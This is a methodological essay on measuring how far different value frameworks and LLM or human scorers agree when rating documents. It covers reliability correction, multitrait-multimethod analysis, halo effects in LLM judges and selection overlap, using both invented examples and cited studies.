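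The width of the interval around a correlation depends on how many things the researcher compares, not on how much each one is rated. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 text samples from 25 language models and had people and other language models rate the models' behaviour. The two sets of ratings for responsiveness correlated at 0.59, but with only 25 models the interval ran from 0.06 to 0.86.

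### Correcting for unreliability

Random error in either score lowers the correlation between them. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(R₁R₂)

In the invented dataset, the reliabilities are 0.85 for the constitution score, 0.80 for the ethics rubric, 0.70 for virtue and 0.60 for moral foundations. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the ethics and virtue scores from 0.42 to 0.42 / √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.56. The six corrected correlations range from 0.46 to 0.68.

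The same formula gives a ceiling on the correlation between two instruments. If their reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.70, they can't be expected to correlate above 0.75, even if they measure the same property. The ceiling can be very low. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language-model judges, human ratings averaged by occupation had an estimated reliability of 0.093. On the usual assumptions, even an error-free score would correlate with them at only about 0.30.

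To estimate the reliability of the virtue ratings, the team can split the readers at random into two halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. Because each half has fewer readers, this correlation, h, underestimates the reliability of the whole group's average. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects it to 2h/(1 + h), so a correlation of 0.54 gives a reliability of 0.70.

Reliability is harder to estimate for language models, because running the same prompt twice may produce nearly the same scores. A reliability of 0.98 from repeated runs leaves out errors caused by the prompt's wording, which rewording the prompt would reveal. A repeatable score can still be invalid, so *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) used five annotation passes to test repeatability and assessed validity separately. The paper points out that asking whether a text mentions AI safety doesn't necessarily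 measure how concerned its author is.

The reliabilities should also come from the same documents as the correlation, because reliability depends partly on how much the scored texts vary. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises a published claim for this reason. The claim was that a reliability below 0.7 shows that a model can't judge well. For example, a reliability of 0.80 means 80% of the variance is true and 20% is error. In a corpus of charity appeals with half the spread in true scores, the true variance falls to a quarter of its value, from 0.80 to 0.20, while the error variance stays at 0.20, so the reliability is 0.50.

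### When the correction misleads

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that the formula is exact only for Pearson's r and approximate for rank correlations. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If both scorers overrate the same fluent pages, some of the observed correlation comes from that shared mistake. If it contributed 0.10 of the 0.42, the corrected value without it would be 0.32/0.748 = 0.43. The formula still gives 0.56 because it divides the full 0.42 by 0.748, including the part due to the shared mistake.

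Underestimating reliability also makes the corrected correlation too high. Researchers often use Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly a score's items correlate with one another. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), the alphas for short subscales were too low, which inflated the corrected correlations. Virtue ratings are at particular risk because kindness and bravery needn't appear on the same pages, so alpha could be low even if the readers rate each virtue consistently. If the team used an alpha of 0.40 instead of the true reliability of 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 0.74.

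When reliabilities are low, the correction becomes unstable. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), the corrected correlation between two scores for training images fell outside the range from -1 to 1 in 70 of 100 image classes. Some researchers cut such values back to 1, which makes a failed estimate look like perfect agreement. *Measured or Real?* proposes the safer rule of correcting only when the reliabilities pass a preliminary test and capping how much the correction can raise the correlation.

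The confidence interval needs correcting too. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error that allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities. If c is the corrected correlation, and s_r, s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the observed correlation and the two reliabilities, then

SE² = s_r²/(R₁R₂) + (c²/4)(s₁²/R₁² + s₂²/R₂²)

With 400 pages, s_r is about 0.041. If each reliability has a standard error of 0.03, the interval for the corrected correlation of 0.56 is 0.45 to 0.67. If the reliabilities come from a small pilot and their standard errors are 0.10, the interval widens to 0.41 to 0.71.

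Correcting a correlation can make it larger, but it doesn't add evidence for it. Contreras also asked the 25 models to describe themselves, and their self-ratings for verbosity correlated with people's ratings at 0.40, with an interval from -0.18 to 0.70. Correction raised the value to 0.71, but the sample is weak evidence for such strong agreement because the original interval includes zero.

A developer filtering a corpus should use the uncorrected correlation, because the filter will use scores that contain errors. The corrected correlation estimates how closely two frameworks would agree if they were applied without random error.

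### Are the frameworks traits or methods?

The corrected correlation of 0.56 between the ethics and virtue scores could reflect a moral property that both measure or only a habit of the scorers. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix addresses this by treating each score as a combination of a trait (what someone wants to measure) and a method (how they measure it). To apply it to value scores, the researcher first has to decide whether the frameworks are the traits or the methods, and either choice is defensible.

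If value alignment is one construct, the frameworks are four methods of measuring it, and the correlations between them are evidence of convergent validity. The team then needs to measure a contrasting trait, such as writing quality, in the same four ways. A style guide could replace the constitution, a rubric about the effect on readers could replace the ethics rubric, a list of qualities such as clarity and concision could replace the virtues, and a classifier for plain language could replace the moral foundations classifier. If constitution scores correlate with style-guide scores as strongly as with virtue scores, the value scores may all be measuring a general impression of quality.

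If the frameworks measure different things, the frameworks are the traits and the scorers are the methods. Scores for the same framework from different scorers should agree, and scores for different frameworks should agree less.

Campbell and Fiske thought the distinction between trait and method depended on what the test's designer intended. They showed this with a 1936 study of social intelligence and mental alertness, each measured by subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. With the subtests as methods, the three measures of social intelligence correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31, too low to establish social intelligence as a separate trait. They then rearranged the same correlations so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary were the traits. Comprehension (0.48) and vocabulary (0.47) showed some validity, but memory (0.31) didn't.

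Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, go further and give traits and methods equal status. In their example, the traits are constructs such as interest and achievement, and school subjects serve as the methods. Differences between physics and biology are meaningful rather than noise, and the same may be true of differences between moral theories.

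### The four criteria and a matrix that fails

With frameworks as traits and scorers as methods, Campbell and Fiske's criteria are:

1. Scores for the same framework from different scorers correlate significantly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Those correlations are higher than the ones between different frameworks and different scorers.
3. They are also higher than the correlations between different frameworks with the same scorer.
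4. The frameworks relate to one another in the same pattern whichever scorers the researcher uses.

In the invented example, the team builds a small matrix by having the model that applied the ethics rubric also rate virtue, and by having the readers apply the ethics rubric. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Ethics, model | Virtue, model | Ethics, readers | Virtue, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
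| Ethics, model | (0.80) | | | |
| Virtue, model | **0.70** | (0.82) | | |
| Ethics, readers | **0.45** | 0.38 | (0.70) | |
| Virtue, readers | 0.42 | **0.45** | 0.50 | (0.70) |

The model's and the readers' scores correlate at 0.45 on each framework, which is clearly above zero and slightly higher than the correlations of 0.38 and 0.42 where both the framework and the scorer differ. But the evidence for this small advantage is weak, because the 95% interval for the difference between the model's ethics correlations, 0.45 and 0.42, runs from about -0.06 to 0.12.

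The matrix fails because the scores depend more on who scored a page than on which framework they used. The model's ethics and virtue scores correlate at 0.70, much higher than the correlation between the model's and readers' scores on either framework. The correlation between the readers' two scores is also higher, at 0.50. Unreliability doesn't explain the gap, since correcting for it gives 0.86 for the model's two scores and about 0.60 between the model's and readers' scores on each framework.

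The matrix is too small to test the pattern of relations, because two frameworks give only one correlation per scorer. Marsh and colleagues describe an index for larger matrices, calculated by listing the correlations between traits for each method and then correlating the lists. Campbell and Fiske did this with 231 pairs of personality traits and found a correlation of 0.84 between the lists from people's self-ratings and their teammates' ratings of them. Three frameworks would give only three numbers per list, so a high index would mean little.

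If the frameworks are treated as methods, the model's 0.70 suggests that two ways of measuring value alignment have converged. The contrasting trait, writing quality, helps to check whether a halo effect explains the agreement instead. If the model's writing-quality ratings correlate with its ethics scores at 0.65, the 0.70 is probably mostly a halo effect, whereas a correlation of 0.15 would make that explanation much less plausible.

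One of Campbell and Fiske's examples shows how a single method can mislead. Interviewers' measures of attitudes towards fathers and towards bosses correlated at 0.64, which might have seemed to confirm a general attitude to authority. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.19. The interview and checklist measures of attitude towards bosses didn't even correlate positively with each other.

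Failure isn't unusual in real matrices. Campbell and Fiske thought that, for most tests of individual differences, same-trait correlations across methods were no higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (Tripathi, Arora and Chakrabarti, 2025) compared an assessment of selected activities with an assessment of the whole job for 46 people doing factory tasks. The same-trait correlations were only 0.15 to 0.24, so the method didn't meet even the requirement for convergent validity.

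A better-looking matrix comes from *EviDial* (2026), a study of automated depression assessment with nine symptoms and five protocols. Scores for the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. These averages were 0.84 and 0.51 in the Chinese-language data, but 0.55 and 0.05 in the English-language data, which also came from different sources and used different instruments. The researchers don't treat the correlations as independent confirmation of validity.

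Psychologists have also built statistical models that divide each score into trait, method and error. Marsh and colleagues warn that the most complete version often can't be estimated, even with simulated data designed to fit it. They instead use several items for each combination of trait and method, estimate correlations free of random error, and apply the criteria to those correlations. A team scoring values could do this with several prompts or rubric items for each framework and scorer.

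### How researchers validate these measurements now

Few people who use language models as measuring instruments do anything like this. Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers from eight social science journals and reviewed 50 measurement tasks from 27 of them. In 28 of the 42 tasks with any validation, researchers checked only one kind of validity, usually convergent. Desai and colleagues warn that relying on convergent validity alone risks passing the flaws of earlier measurements on to new ones.

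The reference scores were often weak too. In 30 tasks, researchers compared the model with human data, but several teams didn't report how well the human annotators agreed. One team measured four concepts in headlines and validated only the one most important to its argument. In another case, humans labeled only 50 of 68,000 posts. With 50 documents, an observed correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.63.

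Many teams reported percentage agreement, which, like pairwise accuracy, is misleading when nearly all documents score zero. Researchers also rarely explained how they handled refusals. One team discarded the texts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated the prompt until the model gave a number. Refusals could matter a great deal for value scores, because excluding the vilest pages removes the low end of the scale, and the narrower range reduces the correlations.

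An interview study, *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), found a similar gap. None of its participants reported checking the discriminant validity of their annotations. For a hypothetical study of how safe people feel in their neighbourhood, Desai and colleagues suggest a simple check, which is to test the model on complaints unrelated to safety. A team scoring values could run the same check with warm, well-written pages that have no moral content.

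### Testing for one factor

The correlation table gives evidence about whether one property could account for all four scores. If a single factor affects all four, and whatever else affects each score is unrelated to the other scores, then the correlation between any two scores is the product of their loadings. A score's loading is its correlation with the factor.

The invented correlations fit loadings of 0.8 for the constitution, 0.7 for the ethics rubric, 0.6 for virtue and 0.5 for moral foundations. For example, the constitution and the ethics rubric should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, as they do. A researcher wouldn't know the loadings in advance but can test the fit without them. Four scores divide into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations includes every loading once. The three products should therefore be equal:

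0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The test doesn't require any correction for unreliability, because the correction would divide all three products by the same number. Here is another invented table, which fails:

| | Constitution | Ethics rubric | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics rubric | 0.70 | | |
| Virtue | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Moral foundations | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The first product is now 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, and the other two are both 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. A single factor can't produce this table, in which the constitution and ethics scores form one group and the virtue and moral foundations scores form another. The average correlation is 0.42 in both tables, so a report that gave only the average would hide the difference.

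In a real sample the products are never exactly equal, so the researcher can bootstrap their differences and check whether the intervals include zero. With small samples the result is usually inconclusive. A single-factor model usually can't be tested with only three scores, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. But if the loadings are a, b and c, none of them negative, the model does require that the correlation between the first and third scores, ac, be no lower than the product of the other two correlations, ab × bc, because b² is at most 1.

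Contreras applied this limit to ratings of responsiveness. The models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, although the judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59. If a single factor explained all three correlations, the self-ratings would correlate with people's ratings at 0.32 or higher. The shortfall suggests that the self-ratings and the judges' ratings shared something that people's ratings lacked, but its interval included zero, so 25 models weren't enough to rule out a single factor.

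Passing the test doesn't show what the factor is, because the calculation uses only correlations, and a shared method can produce the same correlations as a shared property. Suppose the four scores had no moral property in common, but all the scorers gave higher marks to warm, fluent pages, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The six correlations would be identical to those in the original table. Including a writing-quality score would help distinguish the two cases, because a factor that concerned values should correlate only weakly with it.

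Even if the model fits well, the scores may not be interchangeable. A score's squared loading is the share of its variance that comes from the common factor. Its reliability minus its squared loading is the share that is consistent but specific to that score.

| Score | Common factor | Consistent but specific | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Ethics rubric | 49% | 31% | 20% |
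| Virtue | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Moral foundations | 25% | 35% | 40% |

A single factor fits these scores perfectly, but most of what the moral foundations score consistently measures is not shared with the other scores. Replacing it with the constitution score would lose that information.

### From correlation to selection

Developers mostly want to know whether two scores would select the same documents. For normally distributed scores, the correlation determines how much the selections overlap. The top tenth of a normal distribution starts at 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If two scores correlate at 0.5, about 3.2% of all documents exceed that point on both, so about 32% of one score's top tenth is also in the other's.

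Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, published tables that show employers what share of the people they select with a test will turn out to be satisfactory. If an employer selects the top tenth of applicants and counts only the best tenth of workers as satisfactory, that share is the overlap between the two top tenths.

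| Correlation | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 22% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 32% | 44% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 56% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 69% | 75% | 86% |

The bottom fractions overlap to the same extent, so the table also applies to a developer who removes the worst documents. R Project's package *A Taylor-Russell Function for Multiple Predictors* (2023) does the calculation for other values.

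The ethics and virtue scores in the invented dataset correlate at 0.42, which means that about 28% of the pages in the top tenth on one score are also in the top tenth on the other. In a corpus of a million similar pages, each score would select 100,000, and about 28,000 would be selected by both. If the developer mistakenly used the corrected correlation of 0.56, the estimate would be about 37,000.

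Taylor and Russell, by contrast, argued that modest correlations are more useful than people thought. If an employer considers half the workforce satisfactory and selects the top tenth of applicants with a test that correlates at 0.5 with performance, 84% of those selected will be satisfactory. Similarly, when two value scores correlate at 0.5, they differ on which documents are best, but 84% of one score's top tenth are in the other's top half. This may be enough for a developer who just wants a reasonably decent corpus.

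These figures don't apply to scores with many ties or a large cluster at zero. For those scores it's better to count the overlap directly, which needs a large sample. The top tenth of 400 pages is 40 pages, and if two scores' top tenths share 13 pages, the observed overlap of 32.5% is compatible with a true overlap of roughly 20% to 48%.

### Which patterns support which conclusion

| Conclusion | Pattern that would support it |
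|---|---|
| One score is enough | Across scorers, different frameworks agree about as well as one framework does. The value scores correlate much less with writing quality than with one another. One factor fits and leaves little consistent variance specific to any score. |
| Keep several scores | Different scorers agree on one framework clearly better than one scorer's results for different frameworks agree. One factor doesn't fit, and the scores group by framework. |
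| No conclusion yet | The scores group by scorer, or writing quality correlates with them as strongly as they do with one another, or the intervals are wide enough to include both patterns above. |

Either positive conclusion should also hold within genres. If the scores are used to filter documents, their overlap at the developer's cutoff matters more than any of these patterns.

The invented dataset belongs in the last row. Its four original scores fit one factor perfectly. In the small matrix, the correlation is barely lower when both the framework and the scorer change than when only the scorer changes, which counts against treating the ethics and virtue scores as separate measures. But the model's two scores agree far better with each other than with the readers' scores, and the team hasn't measured writing quality, so the scores could have either moral merit or good prose in common.

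Conventional cutoffs don't resolve such cases. One rule of thumb treats a corrected correlation below 0.70 as evidence that two scores measure different constructs, and a higher correlation as evidence that they measure the same one. Two scores correlated at 0.70 share about half their variance (0.70² = 0.49), but half is an arbitrary threshold. The ethics and virtue scores have a corrected correlation of 0.56, so they would count as different constructs under this rule, although the matrix contains almost no evidence that the scorers can tell them apart. A halo effect could also raise the correlation between two different constructs above 0.70.

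Researchers also commonly require a reliability of at least 0.70 or 0.80. *A standard for test reliability in group research* agrees that raising reliability beyond 0.80 has only a limited effect on correlations, but argues that this doesn't justify the standard. Researchers who want to detect a relation can compensate for a less reliable test by using more subjects.

Scoring more documents would help to show that two value scores are related, but it wouldn't make the same pages score highly on both. If two instruments each have a reliability of 0.70 and their errors are unrelated, they should correlate at no more than 0.70, so their top tenths would overlap by at most about 47% even if they measured exactly the same property. For the top tenths to overlap by two thirds, the instruments would have to correlate at about 0.88. If they were equally reliable and measured the same property, each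 would need a reliability of about 0.88.

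## Separating the framework from the scorer

In the invented example, the scores grouped by scorer more than by framework. Reassigning scorers would not solve this by itself. If one language model applies every rubric, a halo effect can make the frameworks seem to agree more than they do. If each framework has its own scorer, differences between the scorers lower the correlations and can hide real agreement. Researchers have measured both effects, though mostly on essays and company documents.

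### Halo effects when one model grades everything

A halo effect is hard to prove because good qualities often occur together. Students who organise an essay well also tend to write good sentences, so even a grader with no halo would give correlated marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on five criteria. A statistical model then estimated the expected mark from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The differences between actual and expected marks still correlated across criteria, at 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the grader. The raw marks correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, so most of the raw correlation wasn't evidence of halo.

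The graders had marked all five criteria in a single call. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper models mark each criterion in a separate call, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This was an exploratory addition to a preregistered study, but using separate calls is a simple remedy. It may reduce accuracy somewhat, since Chen and colleagues' moral foundations labels improved when the model assigned them jointly.

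Human graders show halo too. When language models and two trained people graded the same essays on the same criteria, the more halo-prone person had a leftover correlation at least as high as any model's. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the human graders' results ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calculation and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. In *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024), GPT-3.5's marks for different criteria nearly always correlated at 0.8 or more, possibly because it relied on marks it had already given. The correlations were lower for o1 and consistently low for LLaMA 3 and Mixtral. The paper suggests that these two models judged each criterion more independently, but careless marking would also produce low correlations.

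*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors behind many scores, to about 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Correctness, completeness and style all loaded above 0.8 on one factor, while safety loaded at only 0.10. GPT-4o may have judged safety separately, or nearly all the answers may have been safe, leaving few real differences in safety for any factor to explain. Moral scores could likewise look independent on a corpus of recipes and timetables, because the documents would differ little in moral content.

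Separate calls can't remove halo completely, because the model still reads the whole document each time. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested 25 models on pairs of answers to questions about images, asking about one criterion at a time. In some pairs, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. At best, a model's preferences reflected at least one such conflict in 67% of these pairs on open-ended questions and 84% on reasoning questions. A model choosing at random on two criteria would pick different answers half the time. The models tested are now dated.

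An experiment can show a halo effect more directly than correlations can. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which a model rates one attribute of an asset, with or without a good or bad description of an unrelated attribute. Any shift in the rating is a halo effect. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) changed texts in 18 ways, each aimed at one aspect of quality, and concluded that language models confuse the criteria. A team scoring values could add spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences to the nurse passage. A drop in the nurse's virtue score would show that the quality of the prose affects it.

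### Seven models and the same earnings calls

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) shows how much scorers can differ when the documents and instructions are identical. The study used 1,946 earnings calls from 2024, in which executives of large US companies answered analysts' questions. The answers averaged about 3,900 words per call. Seven models from different developers scored each call on 13 measures, using the same definitions and scales.

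For each measure, Boustanifar and Mansouri calculated the rank correlation between every pair of models. The average across all measures was 0.52, but the measures varied widely:

| Measure | Average rank correlation | Variance from document | Variance from model | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Innovation | 0.76 | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 21% | 62% | 17% |
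| Respect | 0.41 | 21% | 46% | 33% |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% | 59% | 28% |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 4% | 68% | 28% |
| Average of all 13 | 0.52 | 34% | 33% | 32% |

The last three columns come from treating each score as a sum of parts:

score = overall average + document effect + model effect + remainder

The document effect is the difference between documents that is consistent across models, for example when the models score one call as more positive than another. The model effect is a model's tendency to give high or low scores to everything. The remainder is how much a model's score for a particular document departs from what those two effects predict, including random error.

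The model effect doesn't change a model's ranking of the documents, so the correlation between two models depends only on the document share and the remainder. It should be roughly the document share divided by their sum. For integrity, that is 12.8/(12.8 + 28.4) = 0.31, close to the observed 0.32. The model effect matters to a developer who uses a fixed cutoff, because a severe model would reject far more documents than a lenient one.

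Some of the disagreement was about what a concept covers. In one call, Best Buy's executives discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave the call 0.75 for political risk, while Qwen mentioned the same discussion and gave it 0. Qwen and Anthropic's model gave a political-risk score of 0 to more than 99% of the calls, whereas the other five found some risk in 12% to 42%. Boustanifar and Mansouri excluded those two models from the political-risk analysis.

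The models also disagreed on the specificity ratio, which has an explicit rule: divide the number of names, dates, sums of money and similar details by the number of words. The models' median detail counts ranged from 12 to 100, and some models reported about a tenth of the true word count. Using the true word count raised the average correlation from 0.23 to 0.47. An ordinary program should therefore do any counting that a rubric requires.

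The models didn't seem to disagree mainly when their confidence was low or the documents were ambiguous. The average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48 when both models in a pair were relatively confident. Financial analysts also didn't disagree significantly more after calls on which the models disagreed, though analysts might disagree for other reasons.

Boustanifar and Mansouri also compared the average of the models' scores with established measures, most of which count words or phrases. The rank correlations were 0.56 for corporate culture, 0.55 for innovation, 0.29 for sentiment and 0.13 for clarity. Sentiment had the highest agreement between models but one of the lowest correlations with its dictionary measure. The models may all be using context that a word list misses, or they may share a bias, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

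### What averaging over models repairs

If the models' remainders are unrelated, averaging cancels much of them. The reliability of the ranking from an average of k models is

G = document variance / (document variance + remaining variance/k)

For integrity scored by seven models, the reliability of the ranking is G = 12.8/(12.8 + 28.4/7) = 0.76. For the reliability of the score levels, we also add the model variance divided by seven to the denominator, which lowers the figure to 0.51. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that the reliability of the seven-model average reached 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures for ranking, but on only five for levels. Averaging therefore helps a developer who keeps the top tenth of documents more than one who keeps every document above a fixed score.

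However, G can't detect a mistake that every model makes. If all seven models overrate fluent speakers, the calculation counts this as a real difference between documents. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found signs of such shared mistakes when it compared language models and a classifier-like model called Jev against human ratings. On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, the automatic judges agreed with one another more than with people. When Jev made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. Noise in the human ratings or a different understanding of the scales could explain some of the gap in agreement, but adding more language models is no substitute for human ratings.

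Newer models agree somewhat better. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two developers' models rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment, from 0.68 to 0.73 for clarity and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio. They didn't retest integrity, the measure closest to a virtue score.

### From earnings calls to moral scores

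The figure of 0.32 for integrity doesn't predict the figure for virtue ratings. Earnings calls are a single genre, and executives discussing profit margins may show little that bears on integrity, so the documents probably differed less than web pages would. Boustanifar and Mansouri also measured an aspect of company culture rather than a person's character. Their prompt asked for scores on integrity, overall culture and four other aspects of culture together, so each model's integrity score may include a halo effect from the other scores.

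A baseline is needed here too, as it was with moral foundations instruments. Suppose one model applies a constitution and another a virtue rubric, and their scores correlate at 0.32. That is no lower than the correlation between models given the same definition of integrity.

Each framework needs its own baseline, because agreement varies with the concept being scored. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this variation among safety criteria, and suggests that language models are better at detecting clear, surface-level signals than at judging nuance. If so, the baseline might be higher for hate speech than for humility.

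Differences in severity probably carry over as well. Sunkavalli's 12 graders correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but the most lenient gave scores 219 points higher than the most severe on a 1,000-point scale. One model's newer version marked 133 points lower than its predecessor, so a team that upgrades its model halfway through scoring would mix two scorers without noticing.

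### Repeated runs and survey answers

Running one model several times can't replace a second scorer. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* used 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. The people and organisations that made the submissions had also answered survey questions about their concern over safety and rights, and about the importance of explaining AI decisions. A Qwen model rated each submission five times on the same three subjects. Agreement between runs was above 0.994, where 1 is perfect.

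The model's scores correlated with the survey answers at 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights. The 95% interval for the rights correlation was only about 0.07 to 0.28. The scores also had little discriminant validity, since the model's rights score correlated almost as highly with the survey answers on explainability (0.16) as with those on rights.

These results compare a presence score with the strength of an attitude, so they don't show that the model misread the submissions. The submissions were also public statements, and relative to other respondents, business associations expressed more concern in them than in the survey, while public authorities expressed less. For a team scoring the values in a document, readers' ratings of the same document are a fairer standard than its author's private views. The near-perfect agreement between runs would not have revealed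 any of these problems, and averaging five runs doesn't remove an error they all share.

### A design that crosses frameworks with scorers

Separating the framework's influence from the scorer's requires every scorer to apply every rubric to the same documents. For example, a team could have three language models from different developers score 400 pages on five rubrics: an ethics rubric, a constitution, a list of virtues, a moral foundations rubric and a control. If each call scores one page on one rubric, that takes 6,000 calls.

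The moral foundations rubric should score what a page endorses, so that all four value scores measure approval. A dictionary can't be included in the grid, because it only counts words and can't apply a constitution. The team can still report the dictionary's correlations separately.

The control is a rubric with no moral content, such as one for organisation and grammar. It should have about as many items as the other rubrics, and its instructions should be to ignore whether the page is admirable. "Helpfulness" would be a poor control because many constitutions require it.

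Each rubric needs its own call in a fresh conversation, so that earlier scores aren't in the model's context. Giving each item its own call would separate the judgments further but cost more. The rubrics should also share a layout and a rating scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models and found that changing the rating scale alone could shift measured bias by up to 0.93 points. If only the constitution used a different scale, the team could mistake an effect of the scale for an effect of the framework.

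But a common format can produce shared method variance. The team can check for this by rescoring some pages with a different scale and a second wording of each rubric. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, similarly recommend varying the prompts and models and repeating each combination. In their demonstrations, such small changes moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

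Finally, people should rate a random subsample on all the rubrics. Human graders also show the halo effect, so each rubric should ideally go to a different group of readers. A correlation between the groups' scores then can't come from one reader's impression of a page, though readers with similar tastes could still share a bias.

### Splitting a correlation of 0.7

The small matrix of ethics and virtue scores in the invented example is enough for a first estimate. The 0.40 below is the average of the matrix's two correlations between scores that differ in both rubric and scorer.

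| Scores compared | Correlation | What the scores can share |
|---|---|---|
| Different rubrics, same model | 0.70 | Content common to both rubrics, and the model's impression |
| Same rubric, model and readers | 0.45 | Content common to both rubrics, and content specific to one |
| Different rubrics, model and readers | 0.40 | Content common to both rubrics |

If these influences are additive and uncorrelated, the model's impression contributes 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 to the correlation, leaving 0.40. Content specific to one rubric accounts for only 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 of the variance in a score.

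Part of the drop from 0.70 to 0.40 comes from random error, because the readers' scores are less reliable than the model's. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlations to 0.86 and 0.53. The part due to sharing a scorer is then 0.33 out of 0.86, or 38%, down from 43%.

The control rubric, which scores writing quality, helps to explain the 0.30 difference. Suppose the model's writing-quality scores correlate at 0.35 with its own ethics scores but at only 0.05 with the readers' ethics scores. The difference is again 0.30, which suggests that the model's impression of a document affects even its scores for grammar. If both correlations were 0.05, the model might instead be applying its own moral opinions whichever moral rubric it receives. A control about grammar can't detect that by itself.

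The remaining 0.40 isn't necessarily agreement about values, since the model and the readers could share biases. Using a second language model instead of the readers would make this problem worse. If two language models' scores on different rubrics correlated at 0.55, the team would put the shared-scorer part at only 0.15. The readers' lower correlation of 0.40 would suggest that up to another 0.15 came from something the language models shared with each other but not with people.

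The precision of the estimate also depends on how many pages people rate. With 100 pages, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.40 is 0.22 to 0.55, so the shared-scorer part could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.48, even if the 0.70 were exact. With 400 pages, the range for the shared-scorer part would narrow to about 0.22 to 0.39.

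## What comparisons across frameworks have found

Nobody seems to have published a study that scores one set of documents under all four frameworks, let alone one in which every scorer applies every rubric. Searches of arXiv for work that applies several value frameworks to the same texts found none. Those searches were limited, and searches of PubMed and the wider web covered only one instrument, a dictionary of cooperative morality, so they could easily have missed a study in a psychology or political science journal.

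A few studies pair one of the four frameworks with a related account of values, or compare ethical theories with each other. Most don't report a correlation between document scores.

### Principles from a constitution and from psychology

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, came closest to a comparison across frameworks. To find out which principles make a good constitution, they collected 185 from sources including an early Anthropic constitution with 58 principles, Schwartz's theory of human values, proposals from the public and definitions of toxic comments. They rewrote each principle as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that minimizes harm". A small language model, Llama-3-8B, then applied one principle at a time to choose between two responses to a user, making 333,000 choices across 1,800 conversations.

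Two principles correlate if applying them tends to lead to the same choice of response. Kyrychenko and colleagues built a network from these correlations and used an algorithm that identified six groups of closely connected principles. One group is about ethics, freedoms and rights, and another is about neutrality, caution and cultural sensitivity. Both consist mainly of principles from the Anthropic constitution, so a single score for that constitution would combine at least two groups of principles that often lead to different choices.

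The principles fall into six groups, but they may still share a common factor. School subjects also fall into groups, such as languages and sciences, even though marks in all of them correlate. The wording of the principles may also explain some of the grouping. The paper gives detailed results for ten principles in the caution group, eight of which describe what to avoid, and for seven in the rights group, six of which describe what to look for.

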